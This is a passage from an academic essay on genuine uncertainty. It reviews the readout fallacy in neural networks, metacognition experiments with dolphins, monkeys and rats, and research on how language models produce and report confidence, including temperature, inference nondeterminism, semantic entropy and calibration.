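Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, describe a system that passes a transfer test too easily. In earlier work, other researchers trained a neural network to combine two cues, froze it, and fed its internal activity and a third cue into a larger network. The larger network combined all three cues almost perfectly, which suggested that the frozen network represented how uncertain it was.

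But a frozen network that merely passed on its inputs would have done just as well. In the example of the tilted rod, a third population added the spike counts from touch and sight. A "copycat" that kept all eight original counts would let a later stage reach the same answer, but the later stage would be doing all of the calculation. Kalburge and Lengyel call the mistake of crediting neurons with a calculation because someone could perform it on their activity the "readout fallacy".

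To fix this, they require the network's activity to contain the posterior and little else. If a decoder can recover the posterior from that activity but cannot recover the original inputs, the network must have done the calculation itself. In the rod example, nobody could work out from the summed counts how many spikes came from touch.

Kalburge and Lengyel applied this test to small networks that had learned three tasks. The first two were combining two cues about one quantity and adding two quantities. The networks performed well, and decoders could recover the posterior satisfactorily from their activity. But decoders could also recover the inputs from that activity about as well as they could from a copycat's. Some networks were trained on only a few levels of signal strength and then tested on levels outside that range. Those that combined cues behaved as though their uncertainty never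 changed, like the gauge with its fixed margin.

In the third task, networks with internal memory tracked a changing quantity through 40 noisy readings, as a Kalman filter does. They had to infer the amount of noise, which differed from run to run. They tracked the quantity accurately, but their activity contained less information about the posterior than either a copycat's or an ideal filter's. Reducing the memory from 13 units to 5, which should have forced them to summarise, did not help.

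These results show how well a system can perform without a compact representation of its uncertainty, but they don't rule out that training could produce one. The networks were small, and their score depended only on their best guess, so it didn't directly reward them for representing how wrong that guess might be.

Requiring a system to discard everything but the posterior also seems too strict as a definition. A forecaster who estimates a 30% chance of rain is no less uncertain if she also remembers this morning's clouds. Kalburge and Lengyel also offer a weaker version, which allows the inputs to remain as long as a simple weighted sum can extract the posterior. They apply the requirement to particular circuits, since the brain as a whole keeps much of what the eyes send it.

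### Dependence on the system's own reliability

The rain program responds to clouds, guides a skylight and can handle new levels of damage. Suppose dirt on its lens makes the camera report dark clouds every morning. The report then carries no information about rain, so the right probability of rain is 20%, the rate across all days. The program still outputs 30% and closes the skylight every day. It still estimates how likely rain is, but the estimate doesn't account for the program's own condition.

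The filter with the broken thermometer did better once it had a rule for large misses, because the rule made it give its sensor less weight. We could therefore require that a genuine uncertainty estimate depend on how reliable the system is.

A device can give a warning that depends on its own reliability without seeming to assess that reliability. Imagine a thermometer that shows a warning when its battery is low, because a weak battery makes its readings erratic. If the sensor corrodes while the battery is fresh, no warning appears. The warning therefore represents the state of the battery, and it would need to respond to other causes of error before we could call it an estimate of reliability.

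People can take at least one internal cause of error into account. Jehee and Denison cite evidence that people's perceptual decisions allow for the extra uncertainty caused by inattention, even when the image stays the same.

This criterion also shows how to catch a system that copies someone else's confidence, because the copied figures will be wrong if the system's abilities differ from that person's. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on arithmetic for this reason, since the questions that were hard for GPT-3 differed from those that are hard for people. They trained it to state its confidence in each answer, with its actual accuracy on that type of question as the target. The training questions all involved addition, subtraction and similar tasks, and GPT-3's median accuracy was 21%.

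The model then answered questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and its median accuracy was 65%. The mean squared error of its stated confidence was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a forecaster like Anna who always gave the figure that had worked best in training. But on multiplication and division, the model did no better than the constant figure (0.155 against 0.153).

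GPT-3 might also have learned a shortcut, such as stating low confidence whenever the numbers were long. To check, Lin and colleagues built a simple model that used only the length of the numbers, their format and the type of operation. GPT-3 clearly beat it on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177 in this comparison) but only just on the questions with several answers (0.290 against 0.297). This is some evidence, though not strong, that GPT-3's confidence reflected its own reliability. In the main tests, GPT-3 always produced its most likely next word, so whatever ability it had did not depend on choosing words at random.

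### Whether Icard's conditions require chance

Icard requires subjective probability to capture the agent's point of view, respond to evidence and guide choice. The evidence condition covers what happens when the evidence changes, but does not cover what happens when the same evidence comes twice. The choice condition requires the agent to weigh outcomes by their probabilities, which is ordinary arithmetic. Dropping the choice condition, as Eriksson and Hájek would, could only make it easier for a deterministic system to qualify.

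The agent's point of view is harder to find in a machine. The rain program has one in a very limited sense, in that it distinguishes rain from no rain and its only evidence is clouds. A critic may reasonably want more, such as a wider understanding of what rain is, but a random number generator would not supply whatever is missing.

Icard uses the three conditions to decide when variability counts as uncertainty. We could assign a distribution to the images that come into someone's mind, just as we could to the rolls of a die. But he thinks a person's tendency to produce certain images encodes her own uncertainty only if it is connected in the right way to what she perceives and how she behaves. On his account, a system can also satisfy the three conditions without variability.

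### What "genuine" adds

Philosophers and scientists who accept all these tests can still disagree about what passing them shows. On one view, a genuine uncertainty estimate is just the right pattern of behaviour. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The best argument for extending this to uncertainty is that once a system has passed every test, including those with shuffled bulletins and new rewards, we can predict nothing more by claiming that something is still missing.

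The hardest case for Dennett's view is the device that looks up every skylight position in a list. Suppose the position should depend on 20 signs of rain, each present or absent, and on 100 possible levels of damage. A complete list would have about 105 million entries, each "open" or "closed". If the signs are independent of one another on wet days and on dry days, a program could reach the same decisions from 41 numbers: one for how often it rains and two for each sign. No state of the device with the list represents a probability of rain. Dennett has to treat the list and the program alike, although only the program has an internal probability that could guide a decision not on the list.

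It is an open question whether a language model's behaviour reveals an internal state. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that scientists who attribute credences (degrees of belief) to these models generally mean it literally. Keeling and Street think it plausible that the models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Even if the models do, the usual techniques for measuring credences may give false results.

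Another view is that an estimate is genuine only if it has a particular kind of cause, such as noise in living neurons or the system's own experience of being wrong. The case of Carl and Beth is the best argument for caring about causes, because their forecasts were identical and you could predict what would happen when the bulletins changed only by knowing what caused each forecast.

But the present cause, not the history, predicts this. When Shen and colleagues trained a single network to imitate an ensemble, the network learned its uncertainty by copying, as Carl did. Unlike Carl, it could then assess new inputs by itself, even if the ensemble were deleted. Anyone who insists on the right history has to say that this network's estimates are less genuine than the ensemble's, even if both respond to the same evidence and serve the same purposes.

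The remaining view, which has the most in its favour, is that a genuine estimate is a representation the system itself uses. This explains why decoding uncertainty from a set of neurons is not enough, and why transfer is a good test, since a state that guides many decisions can also guide a new one. But the single-celled organism uses its second sensor, so the view needs a further condition to exclude it. The state must track uncertainty from more than one source, and the system must use that state to decide how far to trust something else.

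The hardest case for this view is uncertainty that only part of a system uses. To work out the colour of a surface, the visual system has to allow for the light falling on it, and it may weigh many combinations of surface and light. If it then passes on only a best guess and a rough margin of error, the full distribution guides the calculation of colour but isn't available when the person makes decisions. The person's uncertainty is then cruder than the visual system's. Whether the detailed estimate is genuine therefore depends on which system we are asking about, and the same was true of determinism.

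## Self-knowledge and confidence reports in animals and people

Maria isn't sure whether a shop closes at six or seven, so she hurries. To hurry for that reason, she must be uncertain about the shop, but she needn't think about her own mind. If she also realises that she doesn't know when it closes, she knows something about herself. Telling a friend "I'm not sure" is a further step. She might instead say "seven, definitely" because she dislikes looking ignorant, or repeat somebody else's opinion, as Carl did with Beth's forecasts.

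Psychologists call uncertainty about the world first-order uncertainty. Maria's uncertainty about the shop is an example, and her awareness that she doesn't know is metacognition. An animal could have first-order uncertainty without metacognition, and most disputes about animal confidence are about how to tell whether it has both.

### Two routes to a judgment of confidence

Robert Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) distinguishes private from public routes to confidence, using examples like the following. A colleague asks a psychologist whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. She searches her memory, and her confidence depends on whether a title comes to mind. Then a friend asks whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. She says yes without searching her memory, because she has studied the subject for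 years and knows what six-year-olds ask. The friend could have predicted her success with the child's question about as well as she could, but not whether she would remember the title, because only she can search her memory for it.

We can therefore look for private monitoring by comparing someone's confidence with an onlooker's predictions. Suppose a pupil gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. An onlooker who knows this can predict that she will do worse on the hard questions. If she can also tell which half of the hard questions she got right, she must be using something the onlooker lacks. (Researchers use similar comparisons to test whether language models can introspect.)

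### Animals that can decline a test

Animals can't describe their confidence, so experimenters let them skip questions. In the first such experiment, published by J. D. Smith and colleagues in 1995, a dolphin had to press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 hertz and another after any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed this paddle after the lowest tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz, where it made more mistakes. People who took a similar test behaved almost identically. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* describes the same pattern in monkeys that had to classify brightnesses, line lengths or circle sizes.

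The dolphin may simply have learned that tones just below 2,100 hertz seldom led to a reward, and pressed the third paddle when it heard one. Hampton suggests testing this by moving the whole task to higher tones, with 3,100 hertz in place of 2,100. A dolphin that monitored its own uncertainty should immediately start declining tones just below 3,100, while one that had learned about particular tones would first have to learn about the new ones. The dolphin could also have used its hesitation as a cue, or pressed the third paddle by default whenever it wasn't strongly drawn to either of the others.

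A memory test can remove the cue that the tones provided. In 1998 Smith's group showed monkeys four random shapes in turn, then showed one more and asked whether it had been among the four. The monkeys remembered the first and last shapes best, and they declined more tests on the middle ones. The experimenters had assigned 101 shapes to places in the list at random, so nothing about a shape revealed its place. However, one monkey, Baker, often declined when the shape had not been in the list, although he usually got those trials right. Hampton wonders whether Baker was slow on them and had learned to decline whenever he was slow.

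Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, dealt with hesitation by making monkeys choose whether to take a memory test before they saw it. Each monkey saw a picture, and the test was to pick it out from several after a delay. On two thirds of trials, the monkey could accept or decline the test once the delay ended, and on the other third it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining always earned a less attractive one.

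The forced trials show how accurate a monkey would be if it never declined. Suppose it remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses among four pictures. It will get 50% + 50% × ¼, or 62.5%, of the forced trials right. Its accuracy on the tests it accepts will also be 62.5% if it declines at random, but 100% if it declines exactly when it has forgotten.

Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on those they had to take. They declined more often after longer delays, and almost always when he had shown them no picture to remember. An onlooker could have predicted the last two results, but not which ordinary pictures a monkey had forgotten. Hampton acknowledges that a monkey might recognise something more general, such as whether it is in an alert posture. But this would explain the trials with no picture only if the picture itself triggered the alert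 state. Pigeons have not reliably passed tests like this one.

Later experiments made it harder to attribute the results to training on one kind of test. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) found that monkeys kept declining appropriately across several new versions of the test. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) showed six monkeys five pictures, one after another, and then asked which of two had come first. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two had been close together in the list, and declined more of those tests.

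The monkeys took longer to decline than to accept (1,565 against 1,367 milliseconds), but slowness may not explain their choices. Templer and colleagues found no reliable link between response time and the pictures' distance apart, although that distance did affect how often the monkeys declined. With only six monkeys, the experiment could have missed a weak link. The monkeys also had little reason to decline. A right answer earned two pellets and declining earned one, so a pure guess earned one pellet on average, and declining was better only because a mistake led to a time-out.

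### Rats that wait

Accepting or declining a test gives a yes-or-no answer, but the time an animal will wait for a reward can show degrees of confidence. A team led by the neuroscientist Adam Kepecs trained rats to sort mixtures of two odours, which is harder when the mixture is closer to half and half. In one version, published in 2008, the reward came after a delay, and the rats waited longer when they should have been more confident. Kepecs told Medical Xpress (2014) that rats sometimes waited as long as 15 seconds, and that the length of the wait predicted how likely the choice was to be right.

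A simple calculation can produce this behaviour. Suppose each sniff gives the rat's brain a number, which is positive if the first odour seems stronger and negative if the second does. The number includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The rat chooses by the number's sign, and waits longer the further the number is from zero.

For a difficult mixture, where the number averages 0.5, the rat is right 69% of the time. The number's average distance from zero is 1.0 when the rat is right and 0.6 when it is wrong. For an easy mixture, where the number averages 2, the rat is right 98% of the time, and the distances are 2.1 and 0.4. Confidence after a mistake is lower for the easy mixture because a mistake requires a very misleading sniff, and even then the number usually lands only just past zero.

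So as mixtures get easier, waits should get longer when the rat is right and shorter when it is wrong. The difficulty of the mixture cannot explain such a pattern, because a given mixture is equally difficult whether the rat answers correctly or not. The rat must be using something about the particular sniff. But the number in this calculation represents the odour, and the rat does not need to represent its own mind.

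*Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (2014) shows that brains can compute confidence at least partly separately from choices. When researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, rats sorted odours as accurately as before, but how long they waited no longer tracked their confidence properly.

### How well confidence tracks errors

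Suppose two people each answer 100 two-choice questions and get 70 right. The first is highly confident about 60 of her right answers (86%) and 5 of her wrong ones (17%). The second is highly confident about 42 of his right answers and 18 of his wrong ones, which is 60% of each. Her confidence therefore helps distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones, while his does not.

This ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called metacognitive sensitivity, and it differs from calibration. Someone who reports 99% confidence after every right answer and 90% after every wrong one has perfect sensitivity, but she is badly overconfident if 30% of her answers are wrong.

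Sensitivity usually depends on how good a person is at the task, so researchers need to separate the two. They begin with d′, which measures how well someone distinguishes two things. Each thing produces impressions that vary around its own average, and d′ is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the impressions around each average. Someone who favours neither answer and gets 70% right has a d′ of about 1.05.

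An ideal observer bases both its answer and its confidence on the same impression, as the rat did. With a d′ of 1.05 and 65 highly confident answers, this observer would get about 50 right and 15 wrong. The standard measure of sensitivity, meta-d′, is the d′ at which an ideal observer would show the same pattern of confidence as the person. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency.

| Observer | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | d′ | meta-d′ | Efficiency |
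|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 60 | 5 | 1.05 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Second person | 42 | 18 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal observer | 50 | 15 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first person's efficiency is unusually high. Only 10 of her 35 less confident answers are right, so she would have scored higher if she had reversed all 35. This could happen if she often notices a mistake just after pressing the wrong key. Her confidence would then draw on information that came too late for her answer.

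### Whether first-order uncertainty is enough

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that animals can pass these tests without monitoring their own minds. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, explains how this could work when monkeys bet on their answers. An easy decision goes smoothly and feels good, which makes a large bet attractive, while a difficult one feels bad and makes a large bet unattractive. The monkey's bets will then follow its accuracy even though it has no thoughts about whether it was right.

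A similar explanation works for animals that look for information. In an experiment by Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter, chimpanzees, orangutans and children could bend down and look into tubes for food before choosing one. They looked more often when they had not seen where the food went. If a chimpanzee gives each of four tubes a 25% chance of containing the food, it has a good reason to look, whether or not it knows that it is ignorant. As Koblinger and colleagues point out, a posterior about the world is enough to work out which look would leave the least uncertainty.

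To test Carruthers's explanation, Nicholson and colleagues gave people a task modelled on the monkeys' bets. Participants judged which of two patches had more dots or was a lighter blue, then clicked on one of two shapes. If their judgment was right, they won 30 points with one shape or 10 with the other, and if it was wrong, they lost the same number. In a second version, the stakes were the same but participants answered "yes" or "no" to "Are you confident?"

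Some of the 160 adults in one experiment also had to listen to short phrases and name the speaker's state of mind. This task reduced average meta-d′ from 1.76 to 1.13 when people answered the question about confidence, but only from 1.38 to 1.33 when they chose a shape. In another experiment, with 25 autistic and 25 other children and teenagers, the autistic participants had lower efficiency on the question but not on the bets. They also found it harder, on average, to interpret other people's states of mind. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that answering the question uses the same mental resources as understanding other minds, but betting does not.

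This makes it plausible that monkeys can bet well without thinking about their own minds, but people and monkeys might solve the task differently. The stakes are also a problem, because smaller bets measured caution as well as doubt. If a participant has a 60% chance of being right, the large stake is worth 6 points on average and the small one 2. The large stake is better whenever the chance is above 50%, so someone who wanted the most points should have chosen it almost every time.

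Defenders of animal metacognition can reply that Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before it appeared, so they had not yet made a decision that could feel smooth or difficult. A strong memory might still make the test attractive without the monkey thinking about its memory. Hampton's definition of introspection allows for this, since he would count a monkey that detects whether a memory is present even if it knows nothing about the memory's content, but Carruthers requires the animal to represent its own state as a mental state. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call metacognition, and a monkey could have a useful guide to its own reliability without meeting Carruthers's standard.

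Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, provide evidence against the simple explanation that monkeys base their confidence on how quickly they choose. They trained four macaques to choose between two pictures that differed in sharpness, and to keep a hand on their choice for an unpredictable time if they wanted a reward. Faster choices were slightly more often right, so the monkeys could have used their speed to decide how long to wait, but their waits did not correlate with their speed.

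The researchers then applied a magnetic pulse to part of the prefrontal cortex in two of the monkeys, a tenth of a second after the pictures appeared. The monkeys' accuracy did not change, but they no longer waited longer when they were right than when they were wrong. Their waits were now weakly correlated with their speed (−0.195). Cai and colleagues suggest that the pulse disrupted the monkeys' usual method, so they relied on speed instead. Two monkeys are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is hard to explain if they had relied on speed all along.

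It is less clear whether monkeys have one general sense of uncertainty. Brown's *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* reports provisional evidence of a private signal that works for both perception and memory. In Cai's experiment, monkeys showed metacognitive efficiency in both, but their efficiency in one did not predict efficiency in the other. The 2024 review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor "some memories", a limited claim that fits the experiments well.

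### Noise that confidence estimates and noise that corrupts it

Irregular firing of neurons can make a decision wrong, and one purpose of confidence is to estimate how likely such an error is. *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain* (Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco, 2010) models how this noise affects both a decision and the confidence in it.

The rat's brain can make such an estimate from a single sniff. Suppose it meets two mixtures equally often. One gives a number of 1 on average and the other −1, again with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If a sniff gives the number x, the probability that it came from the first mixture is

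1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

A sniff that gives 1 makes the first mixture 88% likely, and one that gives 0.2 makes it 60% likely. The rule always returns the same confidence for the same number. The rat could learn the rule from how often its choices after similar sniffs were rewarded.

Without noise, every sniff would give exactly 1 or −1, and the rat would never confuse the two mixtures, so it would have no such errors to estimate. Its confidence is therefore partly about the noise, but the calculation of that confidence can be deterministic.

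Jehee and Denison, in the debate that Rahnev and colleagues published, think that people's decisions also allow for noise in their own perception.

Noise can also corrupt a person's confidence estimate after the evidence has arrived, which researchers call metacognitive noise. Suppose a faulty switch reverses one in five of the first person's confidence reports in the earlier example. She still gets 70 answers right, but she now appears highly confident about 50 right answers and 9 wrong ones, instead of 60 and 5. If the switch reversed half of her reports, they would not help identify which answers were right.

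Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev (2021) found that people's metacognitive ability was lower at higher levels of confidence. They explained this by noise that affects the confidence rating but not the answer, and that grows as confidence rises. Zoe Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2023) proposed that people are also uncertain about how noisy their own evidence is, which they call meta-uncertainty.

Misjudging the noise can greatly change the rat's confidence. Suppose the rat gets a number of 1. If it correctly takes the noise to have a standard deviation of 1, its confidence should be 88%. If it wrongly takes the standard deviation to be 0.5, its confidence rises to 99.97%, and if it takes it to be 2, its confidence falls to 62%. A rat whose estimate of the noise changed from trial to trial would therefore report very different confidence on the same evidence, and would be a worse judge of its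 own reliability.

The rat could learn how reliable it is from its rewards. This counts against the self-measurement argument, according to which a system can learn its reliability only by watching its own answers vary. Variation in the evidence may also help the rat learn, but extra variation in its confidence estimate makes its self-knowledge worse.

### The feeling of not knowing

People often feel unsure before they can say why. The philosopher Joëlle Proust considers such feelings central to metacognition and thinks they can guide an animal that has no concept of knowledge. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* describes the more general idea of procedural metacognition, in which an animal follows simple rules without representing them explicitly. For example, it might seek more information when something is hard to remember.

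The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that these feelings are inferences from cues, such as how much comes to mind and how easily, and don't give us direct access to what we know. Someone who tries to name the capital of Australia may think of Sydney at once and feel sure that she knows the answer, although the capital is Canberra. Nicholson and colleagues also note that people often use the ease of a task to judge their confidence. They argue that noticing the ease is metacognitive, but the ease itself is not.

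A feeling can therefore be private and still come from an inference. An onlooker can't observe how easily "Sydney" came to mind, but the woman who thought of it can't tell directly whether it is right. Wavering between two options is a mixed case, because a chimpanzee that reaches for one cup and then another can feel its own movements, and anyone watching can see them.

One could go further than Proust and Koriat and say that nobody is genuinely uncertain without a feeling of not knowing. The waiting and declining experiments would then not show whether any rat or monkey is uncertain, because they measure behaviour, not feelings. Hampton thinks researchers can infer even introspection in animals only by ruling out other explanations, and he allows that introspection might not require consciousness.

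People also pose a problem for the stronger view. A bookmaker may quote a 30% chance for a horse, set his prices accordingly and feel no doubt. A traveller may remember locking her front door, be willing to bet a month's wages that it is locked, and still have a nagging feeling that it isn't. The bookmaker's prices and the traveller's willingness to bet are better guides than their feelings to how likely they think these outcomes are.

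A system that feels nothing could still resemble the bookmaker. It could also have a signal that makes it stop and check, as a feeling of doubt does in people. Those who think uncertainty requires that feeling would deny that such a system is uncertain, whether or not it has noisy parts.

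## Self-knowledge and confidence reports in language models

A language model can readily attach a probability to its answer. Asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, it may answer "Yes" and add that it is 95% confident. That figure could express an uncertainty estimate inside the model, or the model could produce it only because people write similar statements. To investigate this, we first need to know which parts of the system are fixed and which vary.

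### Where a language model is deterministic

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Training sets the network's weights, which stay fixed while people use it. For any text, the network calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a score of x gets a probability proportional to e^(x/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The program picks a token pseudo-randomly according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

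Suppose only two tokens have a serious chance and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the program picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time and the other 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and at 2 it is 62% to 38%. At 0 the program skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score. A user can therefore make the answers vary a lot, a little or not at all without changing the network or its scores.

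At temperature 0, the same text should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He gave a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

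The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A machine that kept only three significant digits would add 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right and get 1,230, because it would round away each 4. If it added the 4s first, it would get 1,240. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can determine which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

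He rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this method in a program for running language models. Yuan et al. (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the precision of the arithmetic also affects whether anyone can reproduce a model's output.

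Horace He points out that the server is deterministic if its input includes everybody's requests, but not from the perspective of a single user, who can't see the other requests. The seed in the dice program made the same kind of difference. Horace He's experiment is also a good example of answers varying without uncertainty about the facts. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, and which one a user got depended on how busy the server was.

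### Measuring a model's credences

Keeling and Street give two reasons for thinking that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to language models. First, researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, not just claims about which token comes next, so these attributions can't be shorthand for token probabilities. Second, researchers want more than useful numbers. Many say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they worry about models that merely imitate a calibrated person. That worry would make little sense if they thought a model had no confidence to be honest about.

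Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the current evidence inconclusive. They take a credence to be a real state that helps to explain what its owner does, so describing a model's choices as if it had one is not enough. Some of the best evidence they cite comes from probes, small programs that researchers train to read a network's internal activity. Probes can tell better than chance whether a statement the network is processing is true, but they might also succeed if the activity represented something merely correlated with truth, such as a desire that the statement be true. Even if probes do detect a belief-like state, it might not come in degrees, as a credence does.

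Researchers try to measure a model's credences by asking it for a confidence figure, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, or reading off the probability it assigns to a word such as "Yes". Keeling and Street think all of these methods may fail even if the credences exist.

They object to asking the model for a figure because its answer is sampled at random, so chance partly determines whether it reports its credence correctly. This seems to me their weakest objection. In one of their own examples, most of 100 reports fall between 93% and 97%, so a single report would usually be within two points of the most common one, 95%. A thermometer with that much random error would still be useful, and at a sampling temperature of 0 the answer isn't random. A more serious problem, which they raise separately, is that models learn to mimic human language, so "95%" may have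 nothing to do with any credence.

Counting answers avoids relying on a single draw, but the result depends on the user's settings. The network with two likely tokens would seem 73% confident at a temperature of 1 and 88% confident at 0.5. Many programs also limit the draw to the most likely tokens that together exceed a chosen share of the probability. If that share were 70%, only the 73% token would remain, and the model would seem completely certain.

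Keeling and Street offer the reply that a temperature of 1 is not arbitrary, because it is typically the temperature at which the network learned to predict text. Sampling from the whole vocabulary at that temperature shows the probabilities that the network actually learned. They accept that this deals with the distortion, but they still see no explanation of why the frequencies of a model's answers should reflect its credences at all.

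Reading a network's output probabilities directly avoids the randomness of sampling, but those probabilities belong to tokens, whereas credences are about propositions. Suppose that, when someone asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, a network gives "Yes" 50%, "yes" 10%, "Absolutely" 5%, "No" 15%, "Probably" 12% and irrelevant tokens 8%. Its credence might be 50%, counting only "Yes", or 65%, adding "yes" and "Absolutely", or 81%, which is the share of those three tokens in the total for them and "No". None of these figures includes "Probably", and there is no obvious way to include it. Rewording the question can also change all the probabilities.

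Limiting the model to a few possible answers removes some of these problems. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's share price. They ranked the items by how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one answer. In the top fifth, 64.7% of the classifications matched what the share price did that day, compared with about 51% in the bottom fifth.

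The probabilities also responded to evidence. When the researchers added that analysts agreed about the company or the news, the network gave its answer a higher probability. Adding words such as "confidence" and "certainty" made no difference. So the probabilities carry information about the model's reliability, although Chen and colleagues rely only on their ranking, not their exact values.

### Sampled answers and fixed states

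Keeling and Street think the random draw obscures a credence that exists separately from it. On Icard's theory, a credence can be a tendency to produce some samples more often than others. One could apply this to language models and say that the network's 73% tendency to produce one answer is its credence, even when nobody is running the network.

Temperature is a difficulty for the theory that credence is the tendency to answer, because a user could then make the model certain of everything by turning the temperature down to 0, although the model would have learned nothing. The network calculates the same scores at every temperature, and those scores fix the 73% tendency at a temperature of 1 before the draw. So even if a supporter of the theory counts only the tendency at that temperature, the draw adds nothing to what the network has calculated for single-token answers.

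The network calculates probabilities for the next token, but not the probability that a longer answer, such as a whole paragraph, will name Canberra. Icard's furniture network similarly contained no figure for how likely a chair was. To calculate the probability for Canberra, somebody would have to add up the probabilities of every paragraph that names it. The practical way to estimate it is to run the model many times.

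In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues detect unreliable answers by asking a model the same question several times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and calculating the entropy of the groups. Suppose ten runs produce "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once. Treating these as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.85 bits, which suggests a good deal of doubt. Grouping them by meaning puts nine answers in one group and one in another, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

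In tests on models from 2023, this measure identified wrong answers better than entropy without the grouping. It cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time, just as the spread of a thermometer's readings cannot reveal a constant error.

Jannik Kossen and colleagues showed in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) that the repeated runs are often unnecessary. They trained probes to predict, from a network's internal activity during a single run, whether the semantic entropy would be high. The probes worked even on activity from before the first word of the answer, so one deterministic calculation contains much of the information about how far the answers would vary. The probes needed sampled answers only during training, just as Shen's single network needed an ensemble. This doesn't show that the model itself uses the information.

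Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2026), provide part of the account that Keeling and Street found missing. They studied base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Although this training scores one token at a time, they found that base models were well calibrated over meanings. Roughly, if 70% of a model's sampled answers to a question mean the same thing, that answer has a 70% chance of being right.

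The explanation is that training tends to remove errors that are easy to correct. Suppose that, among questions a model answers the same way 90% of the time, its usual answer is right for only 60%. Shifting some probability to other answers would improve the model's predictions, so training should already have made that change. But the model can make it only if it can easily predict, before it starts writing, how often it would give an answer with each possible meaning.

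Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected two failures, and their experiments confirmed both. Instruction training systematically breaks a model's calibration over meanings. So does letting the model reason step by step, because it can't predict its conclusion before reasoning. These limits are serious because the assistants most people use have had instruction training, and many of them reason before they answer. Even for base models, the result explains only why the frequencies of answers match their accuracy, and a sceptic could still deny that those frequencies reflect a credence.

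### How a model produces a stated confidence

Someone chatting with a language model usually sees neither its probabilities nor a hundred repeated answers, so they have to rely on the confidence it states. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral on causal judgments, logical fallacies and statistical puzzles. The models strongly tended to overstate their confidence, and token probabilities only partly explained the figures they gave. When the researchers prompted the models to reconsider, their second answers were often less accurate overall than their first. The paper concludes that these models had no internally coherent sense of confidence. Overconfidence alone would not justify that conclusion, because a person can be badly calibrated and still be uncertain.

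Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated confidence ranked the news items in much the same order as its output probabilities did (a rank correlation of 0.74). But for the same news item, its stated confidence was about 0.03 higher on average when it had sampled "positive" than when it had sampled "negative". They call this a bias because the news was the same, though some difference would be reasonable. If the network leans towards "positive", a sampled "negative" deserves less confidence.

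These studies compare a model's outputs with one another. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) instead traces how a confidence rating arises inside the network. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which the company released in 2025. They gave the model a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to rate its confidence in that answer.

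The researchers wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when asked to report it, or assesses the answer as soon as it is complete and stores the result. These possibilities can be distinguished because the network's processing at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Activity at the line break just after the answer therefore can't be a response to the request, which comes later in the text.

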